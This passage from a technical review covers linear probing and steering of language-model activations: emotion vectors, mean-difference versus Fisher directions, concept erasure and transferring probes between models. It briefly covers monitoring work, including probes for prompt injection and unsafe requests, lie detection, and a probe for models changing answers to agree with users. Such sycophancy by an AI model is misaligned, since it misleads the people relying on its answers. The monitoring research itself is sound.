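Next they averaged the activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all the emotions. This removes the vector that the emotions have in common, including the average topic and whatever is typical of short stories by Claude.

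As a final clean-up step, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the principal components that together explain 50% of the variance, and projected these out of every emotion vector.

The clean-up is needed because subtracting a mean removes only what all the averages share. If stories about anger contain more dialogue than stories about loneliness, the average for anger lies further along whatever direction represents dialogue, and subtracting the same vector from both averages doesn't change that difference. Neutral text also varies in how much dialogue it contains, so the dialogue direction should appear among its principal components.

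The clean-up also helps when the vectors score single texts, because even a small component along a direction of very high variance can dominate the score. Fisher's discriminant reduces the weight of such directions by dividing by the variance. The clean-up is cruder, since it removes the top few directions entirely and leaves the others unchanged, but it doesn't require inverting a covariance matrix. It also discards any emotional information along the removed directions.

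Sofroniew and colleagues found that the cleaned vectors fluctuated less from token to token, but that their main findings held without the clean-up. One of those findings came from a steering experiment in which the model chose between pairs of activities and each activity was given an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

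### Testing the clean-up

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, measured the effect of the clean-up in two small Qwen2.5 models. They used 7,417 short texts, each labelled by people with one of eight emotions, and subtracted the average of the other seven emotions from each emotion's average. By the centring identity, this difference is the grand-mean-centred vector multiplied by 8/7. For the clean-up, they then projected out the leading components of 12,810 neutral texts.

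The table gives the results before and after. The valence direction is the average of the four positive emotion vectors minus the average of the four negative ones, and the sentiment direction is the mean difference between positive and negative tweets.

| | 0.5B, before | 0.5B, after | 3B, before | 3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for detecting an emotion, averaged over layers | 0.616 | 0.883 | 0.611 | 0.891 |
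| Cosine of valence with sentiment direction | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Effect of steering along valence | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 1.21 |
| Accuracy of a sentiment classifier using all eight scores | 88.7% | 88.0% | 90.7% | 90.1% |

The steering row shows how far the model's answer about a tweet moved toward "positive". The most effective of fifty random directions moved it by 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.59 in the larger, so the valence direction moved it further than all fifty did only after the clean-up.

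The improvement is large because a single component accounts for more than 99% of the variance of neutral text at the layers used. The smaller model has 896 dimensions. If the other 895 share the remaining variance equally, a vector with a cosine of 0.1 to that component gets more than 99.9% of its score variance from the component. Subtracting the grand mean doesn't change the variance of the text along that component.

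Yet the last row of the table hardly changes. Khan and colleagues fitted the classifier in that row by logistic regression, which can weight the eight scores so that their shared noise cancels. A single emotion vector gives only one score, so its noise can't be cancelled this way. The study did not test this explanation, but it fits the results for both models.

*Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal proceedings, provides weaker evidence. After the clean-up, the correct emotion ranked 3.9th out of 23 on average, compared with 12th expected by chance. This result doesn't separate the effects of the two steps, because it compares the cleaned-up vectors with chance rather than with the same vectors before the clean-up.

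### Replications on open models

Sofroniew and colleagues also applied principal component analysis to the 171 emotion vectors. The first component, which explained 26% of the variance, ordered the emotions roughly by valence, from unpleasant to pleasant. The second, which explained 15%, followed arousal, from calm to agitated. Psychologists use the same two dimensions to describe human emotions.

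*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma-2-27B, with 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used two smaller models and nine stories per emotion. The table compares the components with human ratings of the emotion words.

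| | First component and valence | Second component and arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-27B, with clean-up | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2-27B, without clean-up | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Apertus-8B, best layer | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, best layer | 0.83 | 0.43 |

Valence recurred in every model. The figures for the two smaller models are somewhat inflated, because they come from the best-scoring layer out of 31 or 40, while Hollowell fixed the layer in advance. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation with valence fell from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.14 at layer 17.

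The evidence for arousal is weaker. In van der Ben and colleagues' study, its correlation never exceeded 0.21 when Apertus had written the stories. Hollowell found arousal on the second component only with the full list of emotions and in the later layers. With random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation was 0.43. Hollowell therefore does not count arousal as replicated, despite a figure almost identical to Claude's.

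The clean-up made much less difference here than in Khan and colleagues' study. It removed 18% of the vectors' total variance and raised both correlations by about 0.05. One likely reason is that each vector is an average over 1,200 stories on matched topics, which leaves little noise to remove. Khan and colleagues scored single texts, so averaging had not reduced the noise.

Van der Ben and colleagues only projected out the neutral components, without subtracting the grand mean. This should make no difference to their analysis, because standard principal component analysis begins by subtracting the mean of the vectors, and subtracting it before or after a projection gives the same result. The omission would matter for comparing the vectors by cosine or steering with them.

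Much of the geometry does not depend on the model's layers. When Hollowell averaged the fixed token vectors from Gemma's embedding table over the same stories, the first component had a correlation of 0.48 with valence but only 0.18 with arousal.

Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, compared 21 grand-mean-centred emotion vectors across small models from different developers. The pattern of cosines between emotions was similar in five model families, with rank correlations from 0.74 to 0.92. Some of this agreement may come from the passages, which were the same for all the models. Changing eight details of the extraction together, including the centring, reduced the agreement within a single model to 0.02–0.03, so the effect of centring alone is unknown.

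### Comparing emotions on a single text

After the common vector is subtracted from the emotion vectors, it is still present in the vectors of the texts they score. Suppose the common vector is (100, 0), the centred "happy" vector is (0.1, 3) and the centred "sad" vector is (−0.1, −3). A sad text at (100, −3) scores 1 on "happy" and −1 on "sad", because the common vector adds 10 to the first score and subtracts 10 from the second. Subtracting the common vector from the text as well changes the scores to −9 on "happy" and 9 on "sad".

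These offsets don't affect how one vector ranks many texts, since each text gets the same offset, but they do matter when the scores of many vectors are compared to label one text. Hollowell tested 12 scenarios, each written to evoke a particular emotion, and the correct vector never had the highest raw score. After Hollowell subtracted each vector's average score over the scenarios, the correct emotion was among the top 15 of 171 every time. Hollowell chose this correction only after the first test had failed, and treats the result as only suggestive.

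The vectors also identify emotional passages better than they locate the emotion within them. In ordinary text, 53% of Hollowell's vectors reached their maximum on a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. Over a larger set of top passages, the rate was 51% for the emotion vectors and 66% for random directions.

### Centring within each scenario

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, matched the situations more closely. They wrote 160 everyday scenarios with three outcomes each, and instructed Llama-3.2-3B to respond to all 480 events with each of six emotions. For each event, they subtracted the average of the six activations from each one. They then averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the overall mean.

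This controls for the people, the setting and the outcome, which are identical in all six versions. With a complete set of versions, however, the subtraction itself gives nothing new. If xₛₑ is the activation for event s and emotion e, and x̄ₛ is the average for that event, then

average over s of (xₛₑ − x̄ₛ) = mₑ − g

The right side is the emotion's average minus the grand mean, the same vector that Sofroniew and colleagues' third step would produce. Matching the events provides the control.

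Topics need to be matched across emotions because subtracting the grand mean can't correct for an imbalance. Suppose stories about illness are 10 units higher on some measurement than stories about holidays, and illness is the subject of 80% of the fear stories but 20% of the joy stories. The averages for fear and joy then differ by 6 because of the topic alone, and subtracting the grand mean from both leaves that difference unchanged. Subtracting each topic's average would remove the effect of topic, but it would also shrink the difference due to emotion, as in the earlier example with unbalanced groups.

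Neither method controls for things that always accompany the emotion. Wang and colleagues' prompts told the model which emotion to express, so their vectors could partly represent the instruction. To check, they removed the instruction and added the vectors to the model's activations for new scenarios. GPT-4o-mini judged that 91% of the responses expressed the intended emotion, so the vectors represent more than the instruction.

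### What all the emotions share

Subtracting the mean over emotions also removes whatever the emotions have in common, including the property of being emotional. Suppose the first coordinate measures whether a text is emotional and the second measures its valence. Neutral text is at (0, 0), happy text at (5, 3) and sad text at (5, −3). The mean of the two emotions is (5, 0), so the centred vectors are (0, 3) for happy and (0, −3) for sad. The "happy" vector has lost the first coordinate, where happy and neutral text differ most, so adding it to neutral text would make the text more positive but no more emotional.

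The clean-up only removes parts of a vector, so it cannot restore the missing part. Subtracting a neutral baseline of (0, 0) instead of the average, (5, 0), would keep that part, leaving happy and sad at (5, 3) and (5, −3), with a cosine of 0.47.

Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, subtracted a neutral mean in this way and found such positive cosines. The lowest was 0.32 in SmolLM2, between happy and sad, and 0.18 in Mistral-7B, between loving and hostile. Jeong concluded that the method Sofroniew and colleagues used on Claude does not transfer directly to small models. But Jeong describes that method as subtracting a neutral baseline, when it actually subtracted the mean over emotions.

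The published averages allow a rough correction. The 20 vectors for SmolLM2 have a length of 1 and an average pairwise cosine of 0.357, so the squared length of their mean is (1 + 19 × 0.357)/20 = 0.389. If every vector contains this shared part equally, removing it changes the cosine between happy and sad to

(0.322 − 0.389)/(1 − 0.389) = −0.11

The same calculation gives about −0.53 for loving and hostile in Mistral-7B. The small models may therefore differ from Claude less than the raw cosines suggest.

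The negative cosines between emotion vectors in Claude also need careful interpretation, because subtracting the average makes the dot products between the vectors negative on average whatever the model represents. A negative cosine means only that two emotions lie on different sides of the average emotion. It is still informative that joy and sadness have a negative cosine while joy and excitement do not.

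Subtracting the grand mean leaves only a short vector for an emotion whose own mean is close to it. Hollowell's shortest vectors belong to general words for distress, such as "troubled", "upset" and "distressed", and several of these were also among the worst at separating their own stories from ordinary text. Hollowell suggests that this is because such language is common in ordinary text. Another explanation could be that the grand mean is itself pulled toward general distress, since more than half of the 171 emotion words are negative.

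A researcher who wants to detect emotion of any kind can use the mean over emotions minus the mean of neutral text. This vector is the part shared by all the emotions, which centring removes. A little of it remains if "neutral" is included as one of the classes, as in Jeong's comparison of model families. With 20 emotions and one neutral class, each emotion vector keeps 1/21 of the shared part, and the neutral vector contains 20/21 of it with the sign reversed.

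### Subtracting one model from another

The second average can also come from a different model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, often to give a model a particular skill or behaviour. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 unrelated texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences at each of the first five token positions.

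The original and fine-tuned models process the same text, so subtracting one model's average activations from the other's largely cancels the text's content and leaves the average change made by fine-tuning. No one has to label a concept or choose an opposite. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words closest to this difference vector included "Culinary", and adding a multiple of the vector made the model respond to a request for a joke with baking instructions.

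The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models. They gave an AI agent the vectors' closest words and samples of steered text, and let it send five prompts to the models. The agent identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent with 50 prompts but no access to the activation differences did so in 39%.

Here the useful signal is a vector that the fine-tuned model adds to nearly all its activations. Subtracting each model's own mean from its activations would remove this vector, because the average difference between the two models' activations would then be zero.

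Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. Every training document was about the same subject, so the model could improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time. When they undid the change along this vector, the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their training documents, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting unrelated text.

Adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the trace, even when that text made up one part in eleven. When it made up half, no agent reliably identified the subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace, so the method mainly suits narrowly fine-tuned models.

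## Detecting a concept and steering toward it favour different directions

Researchers often use the same vector to detect a concept and to steer toward it. A direction used for detection only has to separate the classes, so it can give weight to measurements unrelated to the concept if they help cancel noise. Steering along a direction changes every measurement that direction gives weight to, so a steering direction should follow how the classes differ.

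In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, the best weights for telling the classes apart are (1, −0.9), although the classes differ only in the first measurement. Adding (1, 0) to a typical member of the first class turns it into a typical member of the second, but adding (1, −0.9) also lowers the second measurement, which gives a combination rare in both classes.

### Filters and patterns

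This distinction came up earlier in research on brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) call the weights that extract a signal from the recordings a filter, and the way the signal shows up in the recordings a pattern. Suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the signal, so the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the signal reaches only the first sensor.

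Anyone who read the filter's weights as a map of the signal would wrongly conclude that the signal is present at both sensors. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on these weights could cut the wrong tissue. A device that lets a paralysed patient communicate, however, needs only an accurate filter.

In their second example, two normal classes have means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0) and share the covariance matrix

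S = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

Fisher's weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the second measurement, which has the same mean in both classes, gets twice the weight of the first. Including that measurement raises the correlation between the score and the class label from 0.83 to 0.92.

To turn a filter w into its pattern, Haufe and colleagues multiply it by the total covariance V. Each entry of Vw is the covariance between one measurement and the score. For Fisher's discriminant, the result is the mean difference. As in Fisher's regression, the total covariance is S plus a part that turns any vector b into p₁p₀(d·b)d, where p₁ and p₀ are the class frequencies. With w = S⁻¹d,

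Vw = SS⁻¹d + p₁p₀(d·S⁻¹d)d = (1 + p₁p₀Δ²)d

where Δ is the Mahalanobis distance between the classes. The bracket is a positive number, so Vw points along d. In the example, V is [3.27, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15], and multiplying it by (1, 2) gives (2.67, 0), which has the direction of the mean difference.

The identity does not prove that the mean difference steers best. Suppose a later layer of a model scores the concept with the weights (1, 2). A step of length 1 along the filter raises the score by √5, or about 2.24, while a step of length 1 along the pattern raises it by 1. If the only aim were to raise the score with the shortest step, the filter would be the better choice.

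However, the step along the filter is also much more unusual, with a Mahalanobis length of 4.2 compared to 1.5 for the step along the pattern. When the two steps have equal Mahalanobis length, the one along the pattern raises the score 20% more. No other direction does better, because for a given value of u·S⁻¹u, w·u is largest when u is proportional to Sw, which is d. The mean difference is therefore the best steering direction if the harm from steering depends on how far an activation departs from the natural variation within the classes. Experiments are needed to show whether it does in a language model.

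### Both jobs at a fixed side effect

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on truthfulness, using true and false answers from TruthfulQA, and on sentiment, using positive and negative Yelp reviews. They compared 13 members of the w(λ) family and the mean difference itself. They expressed λ as a multiple of τ, the average within-class variance, so λ = τ gives equal weight to the estimated covariance and a spherical one.

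They judged detection by AUROC on new texts. For steering, they added each direction to the activations and measured how the model's preferences changed. On TruthfulQA, they defined the preference as the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the most probable false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured the odds of a positive next word against a negative one.

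Steering more strongly along almost any direction has a larger effect, so a fair comparison of directions has to hold something constant. Sadeghi and Becker held the side effect constant, meaning how much steering changes the model's next-word probabilities after 200 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. They measured this change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

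In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest much closer to the mean difference, at λ between 10τ and 316τ. The best λ for steering was still larger than the best λ for detection when the researchers allowed a quarter or four times as much side effect. The same was true in 59 of 60 cases when they repeated the experiment at ten layers of each model. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference for truthfulness barely steered the model.

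A simple calculation explains most of the result. It assumes that only the part of the push along the mean difference affects the model's preference. The directions at λ = τ have cosines of 0.25–0.46 with the mean difference, and with the side effect held fixed, the push along them can be only 1.3–1.5 times as strong as the push along the mean difference. For truthfulness in Qwen, the calculation predicts 33% of the mean difference's effect, compared with a measured 25%. It correctly predicted where steering would be strongest in all six combinations. It underestimated the effect of intermediate directions for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, so some of the push perpendicular to the mean difference must also have helped there.

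### The sentiment exception

On truthfulness, the good detectors steered poorly, and no intermediate direction clearly beat the mean difference. On sentiment, the best detectors steered about as well as the mean difference, and the best intermediate directions steered 27–56% better.

Much of this exception probably comes from a mismatch between the texts used to compute the directions and those used for steering. The researchers had computed the sentiment directions from the first 120 words of each review, but the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the added phrase. They therefore repeated the experiment with directions computed from the steering prompts. For truthfulness, they removed an instruction that had appeared only in the steering prompts, so that the texts matched. The table gives each steering effect as a multiple of the mean difference's effect. The researchers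 chose the best intermediate direction on one half of the test data and measured its effect on the other half.

| | λ = τ, original texts | λ = τ, matched texts | Best intermediate, original texts | Best intermediate, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
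| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

With matched texts, the sentiment directions at λ = τ became much weaker than the mean difference. The advantage of an intermediate direction disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. Matching also shortened the texts used to compute the directions, which lowered the best AUROC by 0.014–0.025. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of matching from the effect of shorter texts.

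Truthfulness in Gemma showed the opposite pattern. Removing the instruction cut the mean difference's effect by two thirds, from 0.56 to 0.19, which accounts for most of the rise in the ratios. In all six cases, the best λ for steering was still larger than the best λ for detection. That ordering is therefore a more reliable finding than the claim that the mean difference itself steers best.

The separation was weaker for a third concept, whether the model can answer a question. Sadeghi and Becker steered the models toward "unknown" on 4,000 factual questions and counted how often the models declined to answer. On questions where a model's wrong answer varied when the question was repeated, steering with the mean difference raised the share of refusals by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Steering with the best detector raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, so the detector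 was clearly worse only in Llama. When a model gave the same wrong answer nearly every time, the mean difference raised refusals by at most 5 points.

### A worst-case argument for the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker's experiments cover three concepts. Nora Belrose, writing on the blog of the research group EleutherAI, gives a general argument for steering along the mean difference when nobody knows how the model reads the concept.

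The argument assumes that the model computes a linear score for the concept, β·x + α, with unknown weights. The score may track a slightly different concept from the researcher's labels, such as what people commonly believe instead of what is true, but it must predict those labels better than any constant does. Belrose measures prediction quality with a convex loss that never rises when a positive example scores higher or a negative one scores lower, as in logistic regression. The researcher steers by adding a vector of fixed length, chosen to give the best worst-case result over all scores that meet these conditions.

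Every such score has a positive dot product with the mean difference, β·d > 0. If β·d were zero or negative, positive examples would score no higher on average than negative ones. Replacing each example's score with its class average would not raise the average loss, because the loss is convex. Replacing both class averages with the overall average would not raise the loss either, because it could only raise the scores of positive examples and lower those of negative ones. The resulting constant would predict at least as well as the original score, which contradicts the assumption that the score predicts better than any constant.

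Adding d to an activation therefore raises every score that meets the conditions. No other direction has this property. Suppose the mean difference is (1, 0) and we steer along (1, 0.1). Weights of (1, −20) have a positive dot product with the mean difference, and Belrose proves that any such weights can beat a constant if we scale them and choose α suitably. But steering along (1, 0.1) lowers this score, changing it by 1 − 20 × 0.1 = −1. A similar counterexample exists for every direction with a component perpendicular to d.

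The theorem guarantees the sign of the change but not its size, since β·d can be positive but tiny. It also covers scores that hardly predict the labels. In a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1, weights of (1, −20) separate these two classes by only a twentieth of a standard deviation. A researcher who knew that the model's scores tracked the concept accurately could rule out such weights, and a different direction might then have a larger guaranteed effect. If the researcher knew the weights β exactly, the best vector of a given length would point along β.

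The guarantee also requires the exact mean difference. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions and 100 examples per class, the estimated mean difference has a cosine of 0.40 with the true difference d, so most of the estimate is perpendicular to d. The layers that process a steered activation are nonlinear, so a push that raises a linear score may still not change the model's answer as intended.

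### Equal means and linear classifiers

The mean difference also determines whether any linear classifier can beat a constant. As an earlier section showed, none can when the class means are equal. *LEACE* also proves that some linear classifier can whenever the means differ. For two classes, this follows from one line of algebra.

Start with the best constant, which assigns every case the probability p₁ of being positive. Let y be 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. As the weights move away from zero, the slope of the logistic loss is the average of (p₁ − y)x, which is

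p₁g − p₁m₁ = −p₁p₀d

where g is the grand mean and m₁ the mean of the positive class. Unless d is zero, a small step along d lowers the loss. So does a small step along any weights that have a positive dot product with d, which is why weights of (1, −20) could qualify in Belrose's argument.

*LEACE* tested its method of equalising the class means on the language model BERT's representations of short biographies. After the edit, logistic regression could predict a person's gender no better than chance, while accuracy in predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

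Removing a concept can also test whether a model uses it. *LEACE* removed the linear information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of LLaMA-7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. The layer where a concept is easiest to detect need not be the one where it matters most to the model's output. In BERT, removing part-of-speech information from one layer at a time did the most damage at layer 11, although probes detected parts of speech best at earlier layers.

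The theorem covers only linear classifiers, so the network's later layers, which are nonlinear, may still recover the concept. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. The theorem also does not determine which classifier is best when the means differ, or how accurate that classifier is.

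### Detection and steering on 500 concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods on 500 concepts in two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples by working the concept into answers to ordinary instructions, and the negative examples were the Gemma model's own answers.

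To measure steering, the researchers gave the model new instructions, and a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. They chose the steering strength for each method and concept using half of the instructions, and measured the score on the other half.

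| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The mean difference and the logistic probe detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high for steering. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to represent each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick the autoencoder direction that best detected each concept, the AUROC rose to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

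ReFT-r1 shows that one direction can both detect a concept and steer toward it reasonably well. It trains a single vector to detect the concept and, when added to the activations, to make the model more likely to write the positive examples. Unlike computing a class mean, this training takes into account what happens in later layers. Asking for the concept in the prompt still worked better than adding any vector, by a wide margin in the larger model.

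The mean difference's AUROC is above Sadeghi and Becker's range of 0.60–0.89, perhaps because the benchmark's concepts are often recognisable from word choice. A classifier that only counts words reached 0.914. The truth of an answer is much harder to tell from its words. Different models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, wrote the positive and negative training examples, which may also have affected the vectors, because a mean difference would include any general difference between the two models' writing.

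The scoring method also matters. Wu and colleagues describe scoring every token and keeping the highest score, while Sadeghi and Becker score only the last token. When Sadeghi and Becker kept the highest score instead, using directions computed at the last token, AUROC fell by 0.04–0.10 in all six combinations. They did not test directions computed from all tokens, which might work better with the highest-score method.

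### Moving a direction to another model

A lab that replaces a model has to rebuild its probes, because the new model's activations have different coordinates and often a different number of them. If the labelled examples are no longer available, the lab can run both models on ordinary text and fit a map from one set of activations to the other.

Transferring a steering vector from one model to another takes a different map from transferring a probe. Suppose an activation x in the old model corresponds to Mx + b in the new one. If steering moves x by a vector u, the corresponding activation moves by Mu, because b cancels. To use the old probe on an activation z from the new model, we map z back to Nz + c and apply the probe's weights w. The score is w·(Nz) plus a constant, so the equivalent weights in the new model are Nᵀw, where Nᵀ is the transpose of N. The two methods agree when the map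 is a rotation, but not in general.

Sadeghi and Becker carried directions between their three models in this way. Measured by how far AUROC exceeds 0.5, the transferred probes kept 81–91% of the performance of probes trained on the new model. The transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect, a lower percentage than the probe's in 11 of 12 cases. The two percentages measure different things, so the comparison is rough. When they converted AUROC to a distance between the classes, the probes kept 65–79%, which was still the higher percentage in nine of the 12 cases. Part of the steering loss may come from the maps, which fitted texts about the concepts less well than neutral text.

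Alpman and Altun instead tested which probe works best on a new model. They used six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families and fitted a rotation for each of the 30 ordered pairs on 600 neutral sentences. Their four main tasks used an Anthropic safety dataset, XSTest (which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones), TruthfulQA, and hard versus easy mathematics problems.

Mean-difference probes transferred best overall, with an average AUROC 0.054 higher than logistic regression's. The advantage was largest on XSTest and mathematics, while the two methods were practically equal on the Anthropic data. For XSTest, the researchers set each probe's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless requests. The transferred mean-difference probe caught 81% of the unsafe requests, compared with 51% for transferred logistic regression. A mean-difference probe computed on the new model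 itself caught 86%.

They also varied Friedman's γ from 0.001, which gives a direction close to Fisher's discriminant, to 1, which gives the mean difference. The table shows the AUROC on TruthfulQA for the first four models and 12 pairs. "Native" means they trained and tested the probe on the same model.

| γ | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
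| Transferred | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The last step, from γ = 0.9 to the mean difference, lowers the native AUROC from 0.93 to 0.87 but raises the transferred AUROC from 0.81 to 0.82. A researcher who chose γ by its performance on the original model would therefore not choose the mean difference. Most of the improvement in transfer comes from earlier shrinkage, which also improves the native probe. On the other three tasks, the mean difference was at least as good as the other directions on the original model too.

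Some of the mean difference's advantage comes from more stable estimates. When Alpman and Altun split the training examples in half, the mean differences from the two halves had cosines between 0.78 and 0.97. At γ = 0.3, the directions from the two halves were nearly perpendicular, with cosines below 0.2. But estimation noise cannot explain all of the advantage, because more training data did not reduce the mean difference's lead over logistic regression on any of the four tasks. For TruthfulQA at γ = 0.1, a larger training set raised the native AUROC from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered the transferred one from 0.72 to 0.62, because the probe had fitted details specific to the original model.

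Those details tend to lie in directions where the activations vary little. Alpman and Altun found that directions with high within-class variance match better between models than directions with low variance. Fisher's discriminant divides by the within-class variance, so it relies heavily on the low-variance directions, which match worst.

More flexible maps between the models' activations, including neural networks, reproduced activations on neutral sentences more accurately than the rotation did, even when fitted on 20,000 sentences. But the probes transferred less well. These maps reduce their error on neutral text by shrinking directions that matter little there, and some of those directions carry the concept. A rotation preserves lengths and angles among the directions it covers, so it does not shrink them.

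The exception was the prompt-injection task described earlier, where logistic regression still outperformed the mean difference. Fitting the rotation on a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and other languages raised the AUROC of logistic regression from 0.835 to 0.944 and that of the mean difference from 0.781 to 0.887, so the choice of neutral text mattered more than the choice of probe.

Transfer was also worse when the label depended on the model's own behaviour. In one test, the probe predicted whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. The AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for the mean difference and from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic regression. Alpman and Altun attribute 31% of the drop for the mean difference to the models changing their answers on different prompts, which no map between their activations can correct.

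## What a mean difference misses and what it picks up by mistake

A mean difference measures only how two classes differ on average. A classifier built on it fails when the classes differ only in some other way, and it misleads when their averages differ because of something other than the concept it is meant to detect.

### Classes with equal means

Suppose half the members of one class have the value −1 and half have 1, while every member of the other class has 0. Both class means are 0, so the mean difference is 0. Fisher's discriminant multiplies this difference by S⁻¹, so it is also 0. Adding measurements does not help if the class means agree on all of them, because both classes then have the same average score in every direction.

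Yet the two classes do not overlap. The squared value is 1 throughout the first class and 0 throughout the second, so a mean difference computed on the squared value separates them perfectly. Even without squaring, a threshold at 0.5 classifies 75% of cases correctly and misses only the members of the first class at −1. Logistic regression would not find that threshold, because its fitted weights are zero whenever the class means are equal.

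Adding the squares of the measurements as new measurements is not always enough to separate two classes. Suppose the first class has members at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the second at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Every mean is 0 and every square is 1, but the product of the two measurements is 1 in the first class and −1 in the second. Computer scientists call this arrangement XOR, for "exclusive or", because the class depends only on whether the two signs match. An activation with 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million squares and products, so a researcher can rarely add them all.

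Quadratic discriminant analysis handles both examples by giving each class its own covariance matrix. For normal classes, the logarithm of the density ratio is

½(x − m₀)·S₀⁻¹(x − m₀) − ½(x − m₁)·S₁⁻¹(x − m₁) + ½ ln(|S₀|/|S₁|)

where |S| is the determinant of S, which grows with the volume of the cloud.

For two equally frequent classes with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the expression becomes 0.375x² − 0.693. This is positive when x is more than 1.36 from zero, so the rule assigns such cases to the wider class. It misclassifies 34% of cases when each has one such measurement and 6.6% when each has ten independent ones. However, the rule requires estimating a second covariance matrix, with only half the examples available for each. Friedman's second shrinkage setting addresses this by pulling the two matrices toward their pooled average.

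### Truth and negation

A class can also contain different kinds of example that call for different directions. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, set out to explain why classifiers trained on affirmative statements had failed on statements containing "not". They approximate the activation of a statement as

x = μ + τg + τph

Here μ is the mean of the statement's dataset, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector g is a general truth direction. The vector h points toward truth in affirmative statements but toward falsehood in negated ones.

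The mean difference between true and false statements is then 2(g + h) for affirmative statements and 2(g − h) for negated ones. If we score negated statements along the affirmative direction, the averages of the true and false ones differ by

2(g + h)·2(g − h) = 4(|g|² − |h|²)

If g is longer than h, the affirmative direction also separates true negated statements from false ones. If g and h are equally long, it does not separate them. If h is longer, it ranks false negated statements above true ones. Pooling equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, as Marks and Tegmark did, leaves a mean difference of 2g.

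Bürger and colleagues estimated g and h by least squares from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B and tested them on topics they had left out. g classified both affirmative and negated statements accurately, while h was right on affirmative statements and wrong on nearly all negated ones. For this test, they subtracted each held-out dataset's mean and used zero as the threshold, which works well only when about half of the statements in the dataset are true. A detector built on this analysis correctly classified 94% of simple statements and 95% of more realistic lies.

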